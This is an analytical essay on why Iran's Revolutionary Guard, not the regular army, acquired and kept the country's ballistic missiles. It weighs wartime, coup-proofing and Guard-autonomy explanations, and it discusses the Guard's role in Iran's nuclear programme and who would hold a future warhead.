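Libya could not keep Iran supplied for long. In June 1985 Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, the speaker of parliament, led a delegation to Libya, Syria, North Korea and China in search of more missiles. Iran Watch's *Iran's Missile Program* says that Iran offered to help finance North Korea's missile programme in return for technology and the option to buy the finished weapons. About 100 North Korean Scud-Bs reportedly arrived in 1987. Because one of Iran's most senior politicians was now buying the missiles, the leadership could have sent them to the army, but they went to the Guard.

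The number of missiles Iran fired is uncertain. In 2026 an adviser to the Aerospace Force's commander put it at 88. Iran Watch counts 121 Scud-Bs, which fits its estimate that Libya supplied 26 and North Korea about 100. Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the Iranian government, relays one account of about 30 missiles from Libya and another of 30 from North Korea. Even together, these come to about 60, fewer than either count of missiles fired.

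The adviser may have counted only missiles that the Guard's own crews fired, or only those that reached Iraq. But leaving out every Libyan missile would not quite account for the difference of 33 between 88 and 121. Including other weapons would widen the gap, since the Wisconsin Project, the research group behind Iran Watch, reports that Iran had also fired five of its own shorter-range Mushak rockets by March 1988. Whichever figure is right, the Guard ended the war with crews who had launched dozens of ballistic missiles in combat, and no army unit had comparable experience.

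### Khomeini's order of September 1985

The Guard was already working with missiles when Khomeini ordered it, on 17 September 1985, to form ground, naval and air forces of its own. It had set up its missile team eleven months earlier and fired its first Scud that March.

The order did settle an older argument. According to IranWire's *The IRGC Aerospace Force* (2019), Rezaei said that the Guard had planned a navy and an air force since the early 1980s, and that several military and political leaders objected. The plans stalled until Khomeini intervened. IranWire does not name the objectors or give their reasons. They may have thought that a country short of aircraft and spare parts did not need a second air force, and some may have been army commanders defending their own services. The dispute began before the Guard had any ballistic missiles, so it was probably not about who should hold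 them.

Khomeini's order gave the Guard a permanent air arm but did not immediately produce a missile force. According to IranWire, the new air arm was small, flew officials around and had no significant role in the war. Its combat wing started work only in 1989, with fighter jets borrowed from the regular army. *Revolutionary Guards' Pasdaran Construction Jihad*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists, attributes the ballistic missile programme before 1989 to a missile unit of the Guard. Missiles later became the air arm's main work.

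### Whether anyone considered the army

The two explanations differ on whether the leadership kept the missiles from the army in 1984 out of distrust. None of these accounts describes an offer to the army, a refusal by it or a debate about its loyalty. The closest is a remark in the Tehran newspaper Hamshahri (2022) that the army and Iran's defence forces had no way to get missiles from another country. If "the army" here excludes the Guard, the remark supports the war explanation, because the army would have had no foreign seller. But the passage is about how badly equipped Iran was at the start of the war, and "the army and defence forces" may mean Iran's military as a whole.

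The lack of any account of the army claiming the missiles counts slightly in favour of the war explanation. Rafiqdoost and Rezaei have both discussed the purchase in some detail, and Rezaei says Guard officers picked one of their own for a unit they assumed would be theirs. However, both men have an interest in presenting the purchase as the Guard's achievement, and might well leave out a rival claim.

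Fear of the army may also have mattered earlier. The Guard could buy missiles because it had a separate ministry and its own foreign contacts. It had these because the revolution's leaders had built up the Guard while purging the army. In 1983, according to FAS, they also ended the regular forces' monopoly on making and repairing arms and let the Guard open its own factories. The leadership had been strengthening the Guard for five years by the time the Libyan missiles arrived, so the missiles could have gone to the Guard without anyone deciding to keep them from the army.

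### Why the Guard kept them

The war ended in 1988, and the next year parts of the defence ministry and the Guard's organisation merged into a single armed forces ministry that could have supplied missiles to either force. The merger greatly weakened the best reason for giving the missiles to the Guard, which was its separate purchasing channel.

Iran's leaders had at least one clear chance to reconsider which force should hold the missiles. The Shahab-3, first tested in 1998, was the first Iranian missile able to reach Israel. Iran Watch records that Iran held a ceremony on 20 July 2003 to mark its distribution to the Guard, and that more than 100 had reportedly followed by the end of 2008. The defence ministry was already in charge of production when the Guard received the missile, so the Guard did not get it merely by having built it.

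By 2003, though, the Guard had nearly two decades of experience, as well as bases and trained crews. Giving the missile to the army would have meant moving the bases and crews or paying to duplicate them. Members of the original team had also stayed. Hajizadeh, its deputy in 1984, took command of the Guard's air arm in October 2009 and led it until an Israeli strike killed him in June 2025.

The Guard renamed its air arm the Aerospace Force in 2009. Iran International attributes the change to the force's growing missile and space work, which overlap because satellite launchers and long-range missiles use similar engines and guidance. That February, Iran had put its first satellite into orbit on the Safir, a rocket that analysts believe was based on the Shahab-3. The reorganisation reflected work the force was already doing and took nothing from the army.

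Ali Khamenei's part is harder to establish. Press TV's *Architect of deterrence* (2026), a state media tribute published four months after his death, credits his leadership with making the missiles precise and producing them on a large scale. That is evidence of what officials want to claim for him. The missiles did have room to improve, since Iranian sources in 2000 gave the Shahab-3 an error of about three kilometres. The better evidence of Khamenei's involvement is IranWire's report that the Leader appoints the Aerospace Force's commander, on the recommendation of the Guard's commander. Khamenei knew that the Guard held the missiles and could have changed that, whatever he contributed to their accuracy.

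### Missiles as a tool for a coup

The strongest objection to the coup explanation is that withholding ballistic missiles from the army does little to prevent a coup. An army trying to seize Tehran would need troops and have little use for missiles, which can only destroy things. The early missiles were also ineffective weapons.

The CIA put the Scud-B's accuracy at 500 to 900 metres, meaning that half the warheads would land within that distance of the target. If the misses follow the usual bell-curve pattern, the chance of landing within a distance *r* is 1 − 0.5^((*r*/*c*)²), where *c* is the accuracy figure. If only a hit within 100 metres would destroy a building, each missile has a 1 to 3 percent chance of destroying it. Twelve missiles, as many as hit Baghdad in 1985, would have a 10 to 28 percent chance of at least one such hit. Plotters who fired that many would have used up most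 of a small arsenal and warned everyone in the city.

Bombarding a capital does not bring down its government either. The CIA found that the attacks on Baghdad frightened people at first but did not weaken support for the regime for long. Iraq later hit Tehran much harder. Its Scud missiles drove a quarter of the city's population to flee (Iddon, 2025), but the Islamic Republic survived.

Missiles have become more accurate since then, so the objection is weaker today. A modern missile might kill the Leader in his residence, and plotters with troops nearby could exploit the confusion. But killing a ruler does not by itself give the killers his power, as Mojtaba Khamenei's succession showed. The army could also attempt such an attack with the aircraft it already has.

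Saddam Hussein feared his officers at least as much as Khomeini did, yet Iraq's Scud units came under the regular defence ministry. The CIA believed he kept control by approving requests to fire and probably by choosing many of the targets himself. Iran's leaders could have tried to prevent misuse by the army in the same way.

### What the missiles are worth to their holder

Defenders of the coup explanation can reply that custody of the missiles also brings the budget to maintain them, the bases that house them and a say in any decision about war. An army with all of that would be better placed to bargain with the Leader, even if it never fired a missile at Tehran.

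The careers of the Guard's air commanders suggest that the prestige is real. Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, who held the post from 1997 to 2000 and began building underground missile depots outside central Iran, became mayor of Tehran, speaker of parliament and Iran's chief negotiator with the United States. Hossein Dehghan became defence minister and later head of one of the country's largest conglomerates. Hossein Salami later commanded the whole Guard. Guard officers without a missile background have also risen, so the missiles don't fully explain these careers, but an army general in the same posts might have built a political career from them.

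This reply is more convincing for recent decades than for 1984. Eight missiles and two launchers, which the Guard could not fire without Libyan help, had little political value then. The missiles became more valuable politically as the arsenal grew and the air force aged. If the leadership did keep them from the army for political reasons, it probably started after the war, when the arsenal was larger.

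The Guard may have got the missiles because Rafiqdoost knew the sellers, and kept them because Khamenei preferred not to strengthen the army. It may also have kept them because a transfer would have been expensive and the Guard would have resisted it. Under any of these explanations we would expect the missiles to stay with the Guard, so the fact that they have stayed is not evidence for one over another.

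The army probably has the technical ability to operate the missiles, since the leadership trusted it with the Russian S-300 in 2016. The remaining explanations are cost, the Guard's resistance and political caution. The documents most likely to show which of these mattered would date from 1989, when the ministries merged, or from the years before 2003, when someone had to decide which force would get the Shahab-3.

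## The view that the missiles made the Guard a threat to the Leader

The Guard had only a handful of missiles in 1984, and they gave it no power over Khomeini. The view that the missiles armed a force able to dominate the Leader therefore does little to explain how the Guard got them. It might explain why the Guard still has them, because a force that can dominate the Leader can also refuse to hand over its best weapons. By 2010 several analysts thought the Guard had grown that strong, or nearly so. They had good evidence that it had escaped many of the controls on it, but much less evidence that missiles were the reason.

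### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler needs soldiers to fight foreign enemies and rebels, but soldiers strong enough to do that may also be strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) cites earlier research showing that coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the extraconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

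McMahon and Slantchev use a formal model to argue that a graver outside threat makes a coup less attractive to a general. They dispute the usual conclusion that a ruler facing such a threat must arm his soldiers better and so runs a greater risk of a coup. A general who seizes power also takes on the ruler's enemies, and he gains nothing if they then defeat him. Let *b* be the general's benefits under the present ruler, on a scale where 1 is the full benefit of ruling. Let *s* be the chance that a coup succeeds, *d* the chance that the general can defeat the outside threat, and *c* his loss from attempting a coup. Loyalty is worth *d* × *b* to him, and a coup is worth *d* × *s* − *c*. He rebels only if *d* × (*s* − *b*) is greater than *c*. A larger threat lowers *d*, which makes this condition harder to meet.

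Their model uses a single stock of military resources, which helps the general both in a coup and against the outside threat. Ballistic missiles help mostly against the outside threat. In an invented example, *b* is 0.5, *s* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.1. If the general has a 0.2 chance of defeating the threat, loyalty is worth 0.10 and a coup 0.06, so he stays loyal. If missiles raise that chance to 0.5, loyalty is worth 0.25 and a coup 0.30. The missiles make a coup worth more than loyalty even though they don't help him carry it out, because he would have a better chance of defending the country once he took over.

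The ruler in this example could keep the general loyal by raising his benefits above 0.6, and the Guard's budget and companies may serve a similar purpose in Iran. If a coup had less than a 0.5 chance of success to begin with, the general would not attempt one however many missiles he had. So the missiles threaten the Leader mainly if the Guard's troops could already take Tehran.

McMahon and Slantchev find that a ruler who knows how serious a threat he faces can always keep his soldiers loyal through a combination of rewards and limits on their strength. But if the soldiers know more about the threat than he does, he may overestimate it and give them enough resources to make a coup attractive.

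Khamenei may have had this problem. In a paper for Israel's Herzliya Conference, Bar and Brosh (2010) described him as almost totally dependent on advisers for foreign news and its interpretation. Many of these advisers had ties to the Guard. If that is right, the Guard helped to tell him how large a missile programme Iran needed, even though it benefited from a large one.

### Soldiers who stand aside

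Soldiers can also betray a ruler by failing to defend him. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact. Their officers therefore have little reason to save the ruler from an uprising or rebellion, even if they would never attempt a coup. In his account, a competent army stays loyal only when the rebels are radical enough to threaten the regime's entire elite.

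The Shah's commanders did roughly what this theory predicts when they declared the armed forces neutral in February 1979. Much of the army survived, but dozens of its senior officers did not, which shows that officers who stand aside can misjudge what will happen to them.

The Guard has more reason than the army to fight for the Leader, since a government that overthrew the Islamic Republic would have little use for it and might put its officers on trial for suppressing protests. The missiles could weaken this incentive for some officers. A new government would probably still want to deter Israel and would need people who could operate the missiles, so officers of the Aerospace Force might expect to keep their jobs. This extrapolates from Paine's argument and has limited practical importance, because the Leader would rely on the Guard's ground troops and the Basij to put down an uprising,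 and those forces would have much less to offer his successors.

### What arming the Guard does to the risk of a coup

A ruler who arms one force against another reduces the danger of a coup by the second but increases the danger of a coup by the first. The numbers in this example are invented. In any year, the army has a 5 percent chance of attempting a coup and the Guard a 1 percent chance. When the two are equally armed, each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success. The ruler then arms the Guard so heavily that the chance of success falls to 5 percent for an army coup and rises to 60 percent for a Guard coup.

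| Yearly chance of | Equal arms | Better-armed Guard |
|---|---|---|
| A successful army coup | 5% × 20% = 1.00% | 5% × 5% = 0.25% |
| A successful Guard coup | 1% × 20% = 0.20% | 1% × 60% = 0.60% |
| Either | 1.20% | 0.85% |

Arming the Guard has made the Leader safer, but the Guard now accounts for about 70 percent of the remaining risk to him, up from 17 percent.

The result depends heavily on how likely the Guard is to attempt a coup. If the yearly chance of an attempt is above about 1.9 percent whether or not it gets the extra arms, arming the Guard makes the ruler less safe. If the chance is 1 percent without the extra arms, but the arms make the Guard more ambitious, the ruler is less safe once the chance rises above about 1.6 percent.

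No ruler could measure the difference between a 1 percent and a 2 percent yearly chance of a coup attempt. Khamenei was Leader for almost 37 years. Over that time, a force with the lower risk would have a 69 percent chance of never attempting a coup, and a force with the higher risk would have a 47 percent chance. Khamenei could therefore have learned little from a long record of loyalty about whether arming the Guard was a mistake.

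The example assumes weapons that are useful in a coup, such as tanks. Suppose instead that giving the Guard missiles lowers the army's chance of success only from 20 to 18 percent, because army plotters would not control Iran's deterrent, and raises the Guard's from 20 to 25 percent. The total risk would then barely change, from 1.20 to 1.15 percent. The Guard's refusal to put down an uprising could matter far more. If there were a 4 percent yearly chance of an uprising that only the Guard could stop, and a one-in-four chance that it would refuse, the risk would rise by one percentage point.

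### How the Guard outgrew its rivals

The fullest argument that the Guard had escaped the Leader's control is *Pasdaran Incorporated* (Arasli 2010), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis by Jahangir Arasli, an Azerbaijani defence ministry official. (Pasdaran, "guardians", is a common Persian name for the Guard.) Arasli argues that a government can use rivalry between its armed services to control them, provided it treats them equally, because each is then strong enough to check the others. In his view, Iran's leaders favoured the Guard for so long that neither the army nor any other agency could contain it.

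Arasli's evidence, which ends in 2010, is strongest on appointments. The post of army commander-in-chief was created in 1998, and three men had held it by 2010. The first served two years and the second five, and the third was still in office after five. The Guard's first two long-serving commanders led it for sixteen and ten years. Dozens of Guard officers had moved to senior posts in other forces and agencies since the late 1990s, but Arasli found no officer who had moved into the Guard from another force. Guard officers also filled most posts on the joint staff.

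The Guard could recover from a loss, as it did with the defence ministry. After the war with Iraq, President Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani tried to rein in the Guard's radicals and unify the command, and the Guard lost its separate ministry. Khamenei compensated Mohsen Rafiqdoost, the minister who had bought the first missiles, by putting him in charge of a wealthy foundation for the poor and war-disabled. According to Arasli, some of the foundation's money helped build up the Guard's businesses. Ali Shamkhani, a Guard officer, ran the merged defence ministry from 1997 to 2005. He was therefore in charge of the ministry that produced the Shahab-3 when the Guard received the missile in 2003.

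Arasli concludes that clerical rule was becoming a facade for a "creeping coup" by the Guard. Unlike in an ordinary coup, the Leader would stay in office while the Guard took over more of his decisions. None of the percentages in the example above would measure that shift.

Missiles play only a small part in this account. The Guard's influence came mostly from appointments, contracts, intelligence work and access to Khamenei, all of which it could have had without missiles. Its arms factories also helped by making it less dependent on the official budget. The missiles may be as much a result of the Leader's favour as a source of the Guard's power.

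Arasli also considers whether Khamenei deliberately created the imbalance to contain Rafsanjani and his successor as president, Mohammad Khatami. If so, the apparent mismanagement was a sensible policy for a Leader who saw elected politicians as a more immediate danger than the Guard, though it could still have left him dependent on the Guard later.

### Missiles and nuclear weapons

Others have worried about what the Guard could do with a nuclear weapon. The defence consultant Gregory Giles, writing in *Deterring the Ayatollahs*, a collection edited by Clawson and Eisenstadt (2007), warned of a "nuclear coup d'état", in which a faction would seize nuclear devices to change the regime from within. He took the term from a 1978 article by Lewis Dunn, an arms control specialist. Giles argued that Iran's clerics had designed their regime to be "coup-proof", and that nuclear weapons could upset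 the balance between its armed forces and its political factions and weaken clerical control of the military. He wanted Washington to make this argument to Iran's rulers, hoping that fear of losing power would make them stop short of deploying a weapon. He noted that India had apparently still not given its military fully assembled weapons more than thirty years after its first nuclear test.

This warning applies only weakly to conventional missiles, which are of little use for holding a capital. A faction with a nuclear device could threaten to destroy a city, and loyal troops might hesitate to attack the faction.

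Giles writes that during the war with Iraq, the Guard launched missile attacks on Kuwait that went against state policy and were tied to political infighting in Tehran. Such attacks seem a more realistic danger than missiles fired at Tehran. By attacking a neighbour, a faction can wreck a policy it dislikes, and the Leader must then either back the attack or admit that he did not control it.

Bar and Brosh expected the Guard to store, move, prepare and fire any nuclear weapons Iran acquired, because its air arm already did this with the missiles. They thought the Leader might no longer have the last word, although most observers had assumed he would and considered him more cautious than the Guard. Guard veterans held many of the posts in Khamenei's office and could influence both what he heard and how others interpreted his instructions. Everyone in the chain of command below him would also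 be a Guard loyalist. Bar and Brosh thought that after Khamenei's death the Guard might prefer a weaker religious leader, which would leave the Guard with authority over nuclear weapons.

However, the same paper calls the Guard "fiercely loyal" and says Guard commanders and the Leader's representatives are unlikely to issue contradictory orders. The Guard could still threaten the Leader if it is loyal to the Islamic Republic and confident that it knows what the republic needs. It might never consider removing him but still steer him into decisions he would not have made on his own.

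Later events also weakened part of the argument. Bar and Brosh saw President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad as the Guard's political spearhead, thought Khamenei was very receptive to him, and regarded reports of a rift between the two men as exaggerated. Ahmadinejad left office in 2013, and Khamenei remained Leader for more than twelve years after that. Bar and Brosh's stronger point, about who controlled the Leader's information, does not depend on Ahmadinejad.

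### How the Leader watches the Guard

The main reply to all these warnings is that the Guard needs the Leader. Arasli himself describes the relationship as a symbiosis in which the Guard offers armed support and loyalty in return for endorsement and money. Khamenei, whose own position was insecure when he took office in 1989, gave Guard commanders and veterans control of foundations that were exempt from outside oversight. After Ahmadinejad's election in 2005, the Guard's engineering arm and related companies won over 750 government contracts in oil and gas alone. A new government could cancel the contracts and audit the foundations, so a Guard officer with a stake in them has good reason to protect the current system.

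The Leader can also use his power of appointment, which extends down to the commanders of some important units, such as the Tehran garrison. In 2007 Khamenei replaced the Guard's commander, Yahya Rahim Safavi, with Mohammad Ali Jafari, who was close to him. At the same time, he made Safavi, who was on bad terms with Jafari, his own military adviser. Arasli sees this as an attempt to keep commanders competing with one another. Safavi's replacement also suggests that the long terms of Guard commanders do not prove that the Leader could not remove them, since Safavi left after ten years and Arasli mentions no resistance.

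Clerics are another check. Arasli cites an estimate of 270 clerics across Iran's armed forces, who give religious instruction, test loyalty and report to the Leader. According to Bar and Brosh, such clerics often gave units operational instructions during the war with Iraq, and officers followed them because they feared senior clerics. But Bar and Brosh found no sign that the clerics had ever held formal power to command. If a cleric contradicted a Guard commander, officers would have to judge how strong the Leader was before deciding whom to obey, so the clerics would be least useful when the Leader was weak and most needed them.

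The Guard had also begun to absorb its overseers. By 2010 it was training its own clerics instead of taking them from religious schools. Hossein Taeb, a cleric who led the Basij and then the Guard's intelligence bureau, had joined the Guard in 1982, and Arasli judges that he probably owed more to it than to the clergy. Golkar reports that army officials once helped run counterintelligence. They would have been harder for the Guard to win over.

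Factional splits within the Guard protect the Leader even when his overseers fail to. Guard commanders compete for posts and contracts, and Giles describes hardline senior clerics who act as patrons to parts of the security forces. A Guard general planning a coup would have to recruit colleagues who might gain more by reporting him.

But most of these restraints protect the Leader's office more than the man who holds it. The Guard needs someone with the authority to appoint its commanders, approve its budgets and shield its companies from parliament. A weak Leader who signed whatever the Guard sent him would do this as well as a strong one, perhaps better. The Guard's dependence on the office is therefore a good reason to expect that it won't stage a coup, but it gives little assurance that the Guard will obey orders it dislikes.

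### Telling dependence from obedience

When the Leader and the Guard want the same thing, the Guard acts the same way whether it obeys him or dominates him. Most of their public behavior, including the Guard's declarations of loyalty and the Leader's praise for its missiles, therefore does not show which of them is in control. Better evidence comes from how the Guard responded when he gave orders that would deprive it of money, independence or weapons.

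The Guard's loss of its ministry after the war is evidence both for and against this view. The Guard gave up the ministry, as an obedient force would. But Khamenei compensated Rafiqdoost, and within a decade a Guard officer, Shamkhani, was running the merged ministry. It would help to know whether Khamenei wanted Shamkhani there or accepted him under pressure.

Another example is the *Karine-A*, a ship carrying Iranian weapons that Israel intercepted in 2002. Arasli says the weapons were meant for Hezbollah and that the Guard arranged the shipment without telling the Supreme National Security Council, which he treats as evidence of the Guard's independence. But the council only advises, and Khamenei could have approved the shipment privately. Showing that the Guard disobeyed him would require evidence that he had forbidden the shipment or that he punished those responsible once he found out.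 If he learned of it only from the news and punished nobody, that would suggest he was unable or unwilling to discipline the Guard.

Records from Khamenei's office could help test the claim that the Guard controlled the information he received. If he usually settled on a policy before the Guard's advice reached him, or sometimes overruled that advice after hearing from diplomats or army officers, then his advisers did not fully control him. But his formal right to decide would mean much less if he rarely saw an assessment that had not passed through Guard veterans.

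A change of Leader also helps show why the Guard obeys, because a new Leader starts with fewer personal ties to the commanders and less power to reward them. The Guard should obey him too if it obeyed his predecessor out of conviction, but should bargain harder if it obeyed for money and protection. The succession of March 2026 is therefore an important case.

The most direct test of the Guard's obedience would be an order from the Leader to transfer a brigade of medium-range missiles from the Aerospace Force to the army. The Guard would lose money, status and its monopoly on striking Israel with ballistic missiles. If it still handed over working launchers and trained crews, that would be strong evidence of obedience. If it delayed, sent obsolete equipment or persuaded him to withdraw the order, it would be keeping the missiles because he could not take them away. No Leader is known to have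 given such an order, perhaps because none wanted to or because none was sure the Guard would comply.

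## How much of the missile and nuclear work the Guard controls

The Guard operates almost all of Iran's longer-range ballistic missiles, but the army has short-range missiles and long-range drones. The defence ministry, which army officers have sometimes run, builds many of the weapons that the Guard fires. Nuclear work has involved the ministry, a civilian agency and a number of Guard officers. If Iran's leaders had kept the longer-range missiles from the army out of fear, they might have been expected to keep it away from the drones and the missile factories too.

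### Missiles by type and range

The Defense Intelligence Agency states without qualification that the Guard operates Iran's missile force. The evidence for individual missiles is weaker. Iran Watch's *Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) Aerospace Force*, a profile last updated in August 2020, cites the agency only for the force's anti-ship and air defence missiles. It says the force "reportedly" controls the Shahab-3 and the other missiles for striking land targets. The handover ceremony of 2003 leaves little doubt that the Guard controls the Shahab-3, but the Guard and the regular army may share some of the shorter-range types.

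| Type | Guard's Aerospace Force | Army |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-range ballistic (1,000–3,000 km) | Shahab-3 | None reported |
| Short-range ballistic (up to 1,000 km) | Shahab-1, Shahab-2, Fateh, Qiam, Tondar | Some weapons under 500 km, types not named |
| Other short-range missiles and rockets | Fajr, Nazeat, Zelzal | Some, types not named |
| Anti-ship ballistic | Hormuz-1, Hormuz-2, Khalij Fars | Not known |
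| Surface-to-air | Raad, Sayyad, Tabas, Third of Khordad | S-300 and others |

Less is known about the army's missiles. Ghoshal (2023) writes in *How IRGC Manages Iran's Strategic Missiles* that the army controls short-range missiles and rockets and occasionally test-fires them, but she names no types and cites no sources. In Newsweek's *How Iran's Other Army Is Fighting the War* (May 2026), Shahryar Pasandieh, a security analyst at the University of Toronto, says the army's ground force has been upgrading its strike weapons with ranges below 500 kilometres. He considers them far inferior to those of the Guard's ground force, and even further behind those of the Guard's Aerospace Force.

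A weapon with that range could hit Tehran from Isfahan, which is less than 400 kilometres away. The army's missiles therefore weaken the coup explanation, unless the leadership stations them out of range of Tehran or watches them closely. Neither Ghoshal nor Pasandieh says where the army keeps them.

### What the army fired and flew in the 2026 war

In the June 2025 war, the army carried out its first major mobilisation in decades, launching Arash drones in response to Israel's strikes. It did more in 2026. Pasandieh says there is documentary evidence that army strike drones hit targets across the region, not only in Israel. Newsweek cites reports that in March at least one army F-5, an American fighter designed in the 1950s, got through the air defences at Camp Buehring, a US base in Kuwait. Pasandieh thinks the air force had been instructed before the war to attempt such attacks on the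 Gulf states.

Ashkan Hashemipour, an Iran analyst at Oxford, says the army's role is mainly defensive because it controls the air defences. He attributes the missile strikes on Israel and the missile and drone attacks on the Gulf states to the Guard. He and Pasandieh seem to disagree about who flew some of the drones, but neither says the army fired a ballistic missile.

The drones are a bigger problem for the coup explanation than the short-range missiles are. A drone that can fly from Iran to Israel can also reach Tehran from most of the army's bases. It can't hold a city any more than a ballistic missile can, but it is much more accurate than the Scuds of the 1980s. Yet the leadership let the army have such drones, and apparently let it use them in two wars.

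### Who makes the missiles

The defence ministry's missile manufacturer, the Aerospace Industries Organization, reportedly delivered Hoveizeh cruise missiles to the Aerospace Force in 2019. The ministry had earlier supplied the Shahab-3 in a similar way. Iran now produces its own missiles but, according to USIP, still has to import some key components.

The Guard also develops missiles itself. *Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps Aerospace Force (IRGC-ASF)*, a report from the Israeli research centre Alma, describes the Aerospace Force's Self-Sufficiency Jihad Organization as an independent research and development organisation. Ghoshal credits the Aerospace Force with developing the Fattah, a missile with a range of 1,400 kilometres that Iran unveiled in 2023.

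The Guard's space launches are better evidence that it can develop rockets. In 2019 the Defense Intelligence Agency said that two civilian space bodies and the defence ministry oversaw Iran's satellite launchers. In April 2020 the Guard reportedly put a military satellite into orbit from its own base near Shahroud, on a three-stage rocket called the Qased, so it apparently had a launcher programme separate from the one the agency described. But the rocket's first stage was reportedly a Ghadr ballistic missile, which derives from the Shahab-3, so the Guard was probably still building on the ministry's work.

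The Guard has a practical reason to want its own engineers, since many of Iran's missiles have failed in past attacks. *If Iran Gets the Bomb* (Eisenstadt 2024), a study for the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, reports that only 4 of the 7 missiles Iran fired at Syria in June 2017 reached their targets, and 12 of the 16 it fired at Iraq in January 2020. About half of the roughly 120 ballistic missiles it launched in April 2024 reached Israel, and 180 of 200 did so that October. Eisenstadt does not know whether design flaws, poor quality control or sabotage caused the failures. All three can start in a factory, and the Guard would have less power to correct them if it depended on someone else's.

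Some of the ministers who headed the defence ministry, which builds the longer-range missiles, came from the army, which has none. Amir Hatami, the minister in 2019, was the first army officer to hold the post since the ministry was created in 1989. Aziz Nasirzadeh, another officer with an army background, was minister when the 2026 war began.

This does not mean the army controlled production. Hatami played a significant part in modernising the armed forces, but as minister he was outside the chain of command and had no launchers or missile crews. Guard officers could also run important projects inside the ministry whoever was minister, as they did with nuclear weapons research.

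### The AMAD plan and the Shahab-3

Iran began studying how to build a nuclear weapon in the mid-1980s, during its war with Iraq. In the late 1990s, fearing that Iraq was reviving its own nuclear programme, it started a secret crash effort called the AMAD plan. Most of what outsiders know about the plan comes from two reports, from 2011 and 2015, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, and from documents that Israeli intelligence took from an Iranian archive in 2018. Eisenstadt draws on all of these but warns that the Israelis took only about a fifth of the archive. Iran has long denied that it sought a bomb.

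The plan called for a first weapon by late 2002 and five missile warheads by early 2003, including one for a possible underground test. The scientists were working on an implosion device, in which conventional explosives compress a core of weapons-grade uranium until a nuclear chain reaction starts. They meant it to fit inside the Shahab-3's re-entry vehicle, the nose section that carries the warhead back through the atmosphere. The device was about 560 millimetres across, and the chamber for it was about 600.

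The work fell behind schedule, and Iran stopped most of it in 2003, after the programme was exposed and the US invaded Iraq. By then the scientists had apparently designed and tested most of the main components. David Albright, who has studied the archive, thinks several of them may still need work, including the uranium core and the neutron initiator, which starts the chain reaction.

When the Guard formally received the Shahab-3 in July 2003, Iran had already been designing a nuclear warhead for it. Ali Khamenei almost certainly knew this. According to the archive documents, a Supreme Council for Advanced Technologies oversaw the AMAD plan from 1998 and reported to him regularly. By assigning the missile to the Guard, the leadership was probably also deciding who would fire Iran's first nuclear weapon if it ever built one.

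The nuclear plan makes the 2003 decision look more political than it would for an ordinary missile, because a leader with any doubts about the army would have had a strong reason to keep this missile away from it. But the plan also strengthened the practical argument for the Guard, since a country would not want to entrust its first nuclear warheads to crews still learning to operate the missile.

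### The people behind the nuclear work

The council that oversaw the AMAD plan reportedly included the president, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, the defence minister, the head of the Atomic Energy Organization and possibly the foreign minister. Eisenstadt does not list the Guard's commander as a member, but the defence minister at the time, Ali Shamkhani, was a Guard officer.

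The defence ministry administered the weapons research, but Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a Guard brigadier general, led it, and many of his subordinates were also Guard officers. From 2011 until Israel killed him in 2020, he headed the AMAD plan's successor, a ministry research organisation known by its Persian initials, SPND. Eisenstadt thinks some low-level weapons work may have continued for nearly a decade after 2003 and may have resumed shortly before he wrote.

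The ministry was formally in charge of the weapons research, but a Guard officer might have felt more loyalty to the Guard than to the minister, so it is too simple to say that either body ran it. Settling this would require knowing who could dismiss Fakhrizadeh and whose orders he followed when the two organisations disagreed.

The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, a civilian agency, has run the enrichment plants and the nuclear power station at Bushehr. A bomb programme would need uranium from the agency, so the Guard could not have built a weapon without people from outside its ranks. Kamran Bokhari of the Middle East Policy Council, also speaking to Newsweek, includes the nuclear programme among the things the Guard controls. That may fairly describe the Guard's political influence, but it overlooks the civilian agency's role.

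The Guard protects the nuclear sites. In 2022 it created a Nuclear Protection and Security Corps under Brigadier General Ahmad Haghtalab. By then, Israeli agents had killed senior scientists and stolen the nuclear archive, and saboteurs had damaged important plants. In April 2024 Haghtalab went beyond site security to comment on national policy, saying publicly that Iran might reconsider its nuclear doctrine if Israel threatened to attack its nuclear centres.

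Haghtalab's troops guard the site, while the agency's engineers run the centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Guarding the plant doesn't give the troops custody of what is in it, but in a crisis that could change quickly, because armed men at the gate can decide what leaves and who goes in.

### Who would hold a warhead

Eisenstadt expects the Guard to have operational control of most, if not all, of any nuclear weapons Iran builds, with the Aerospace Force in charge of nuclear missiles. Bar and Brosh predicted much the same in 2010. Eisenstadt argues that missiles would carry the first weapons because they are easier to protect than aircraft and harder to intercept, and the Guard already operates them. Fakhrizadeh's leadership of the research also suggests that the Guard would have control. Eisenstadt expects Iran's leaders to choose custodians with personal or family ties to senior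 politicians and officers. Quinlivan found that Arab rulers filled their most sensitive military posts in a similar way.

Eisenstadt wrote in November 2024 that Iran might have to involve the army if it wanted to deliver nuclear weapons by air or sea. The army's air force has F-4, F-14 and Su-24 aircraft, whereas the Guard's only fighter-bomber is the Su-22, and the army's navy has larger ships that can operate far from Iran's coast. Iran's options would be narrower if the Guard refused to share. But the army has less to offer a nuclear force now than it did then. American attacks have done enormous damage to its larger warships, and Pasandieh describes its combat aircraft as highly obsolescent and rarely ready to fly.

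The Guard might not hold complete weapons, though. Eisenstadt describes an option in which Iran keeps its weapons unassembled and apart from the missiles, to protect them from sabotage, theft and unauthorised use. He mentions that hardliners in the Guard might use a weapon without permission. The Leader could then leave the missiles with the Aerospace Force and give the uranium cores to another organisation, so that neither could use a weapon alone. This would help prevent a faction from seizing a weapon, a risk Giles had warned about.

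The drawback is that assembling the weapons would take time and require two organisations to find each other in the middle of a war. After the strikes of 2025 and 2026, Iran's leaders might worry more about losing their weapons before they could use them than about a disloyal Guard. If so, they would have a reason to give the Guard complete warheads.

### The uranium in late 2026

According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that it could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium. The agency also did not know where another 8,599.6 kilograms of lower-enriched material was.

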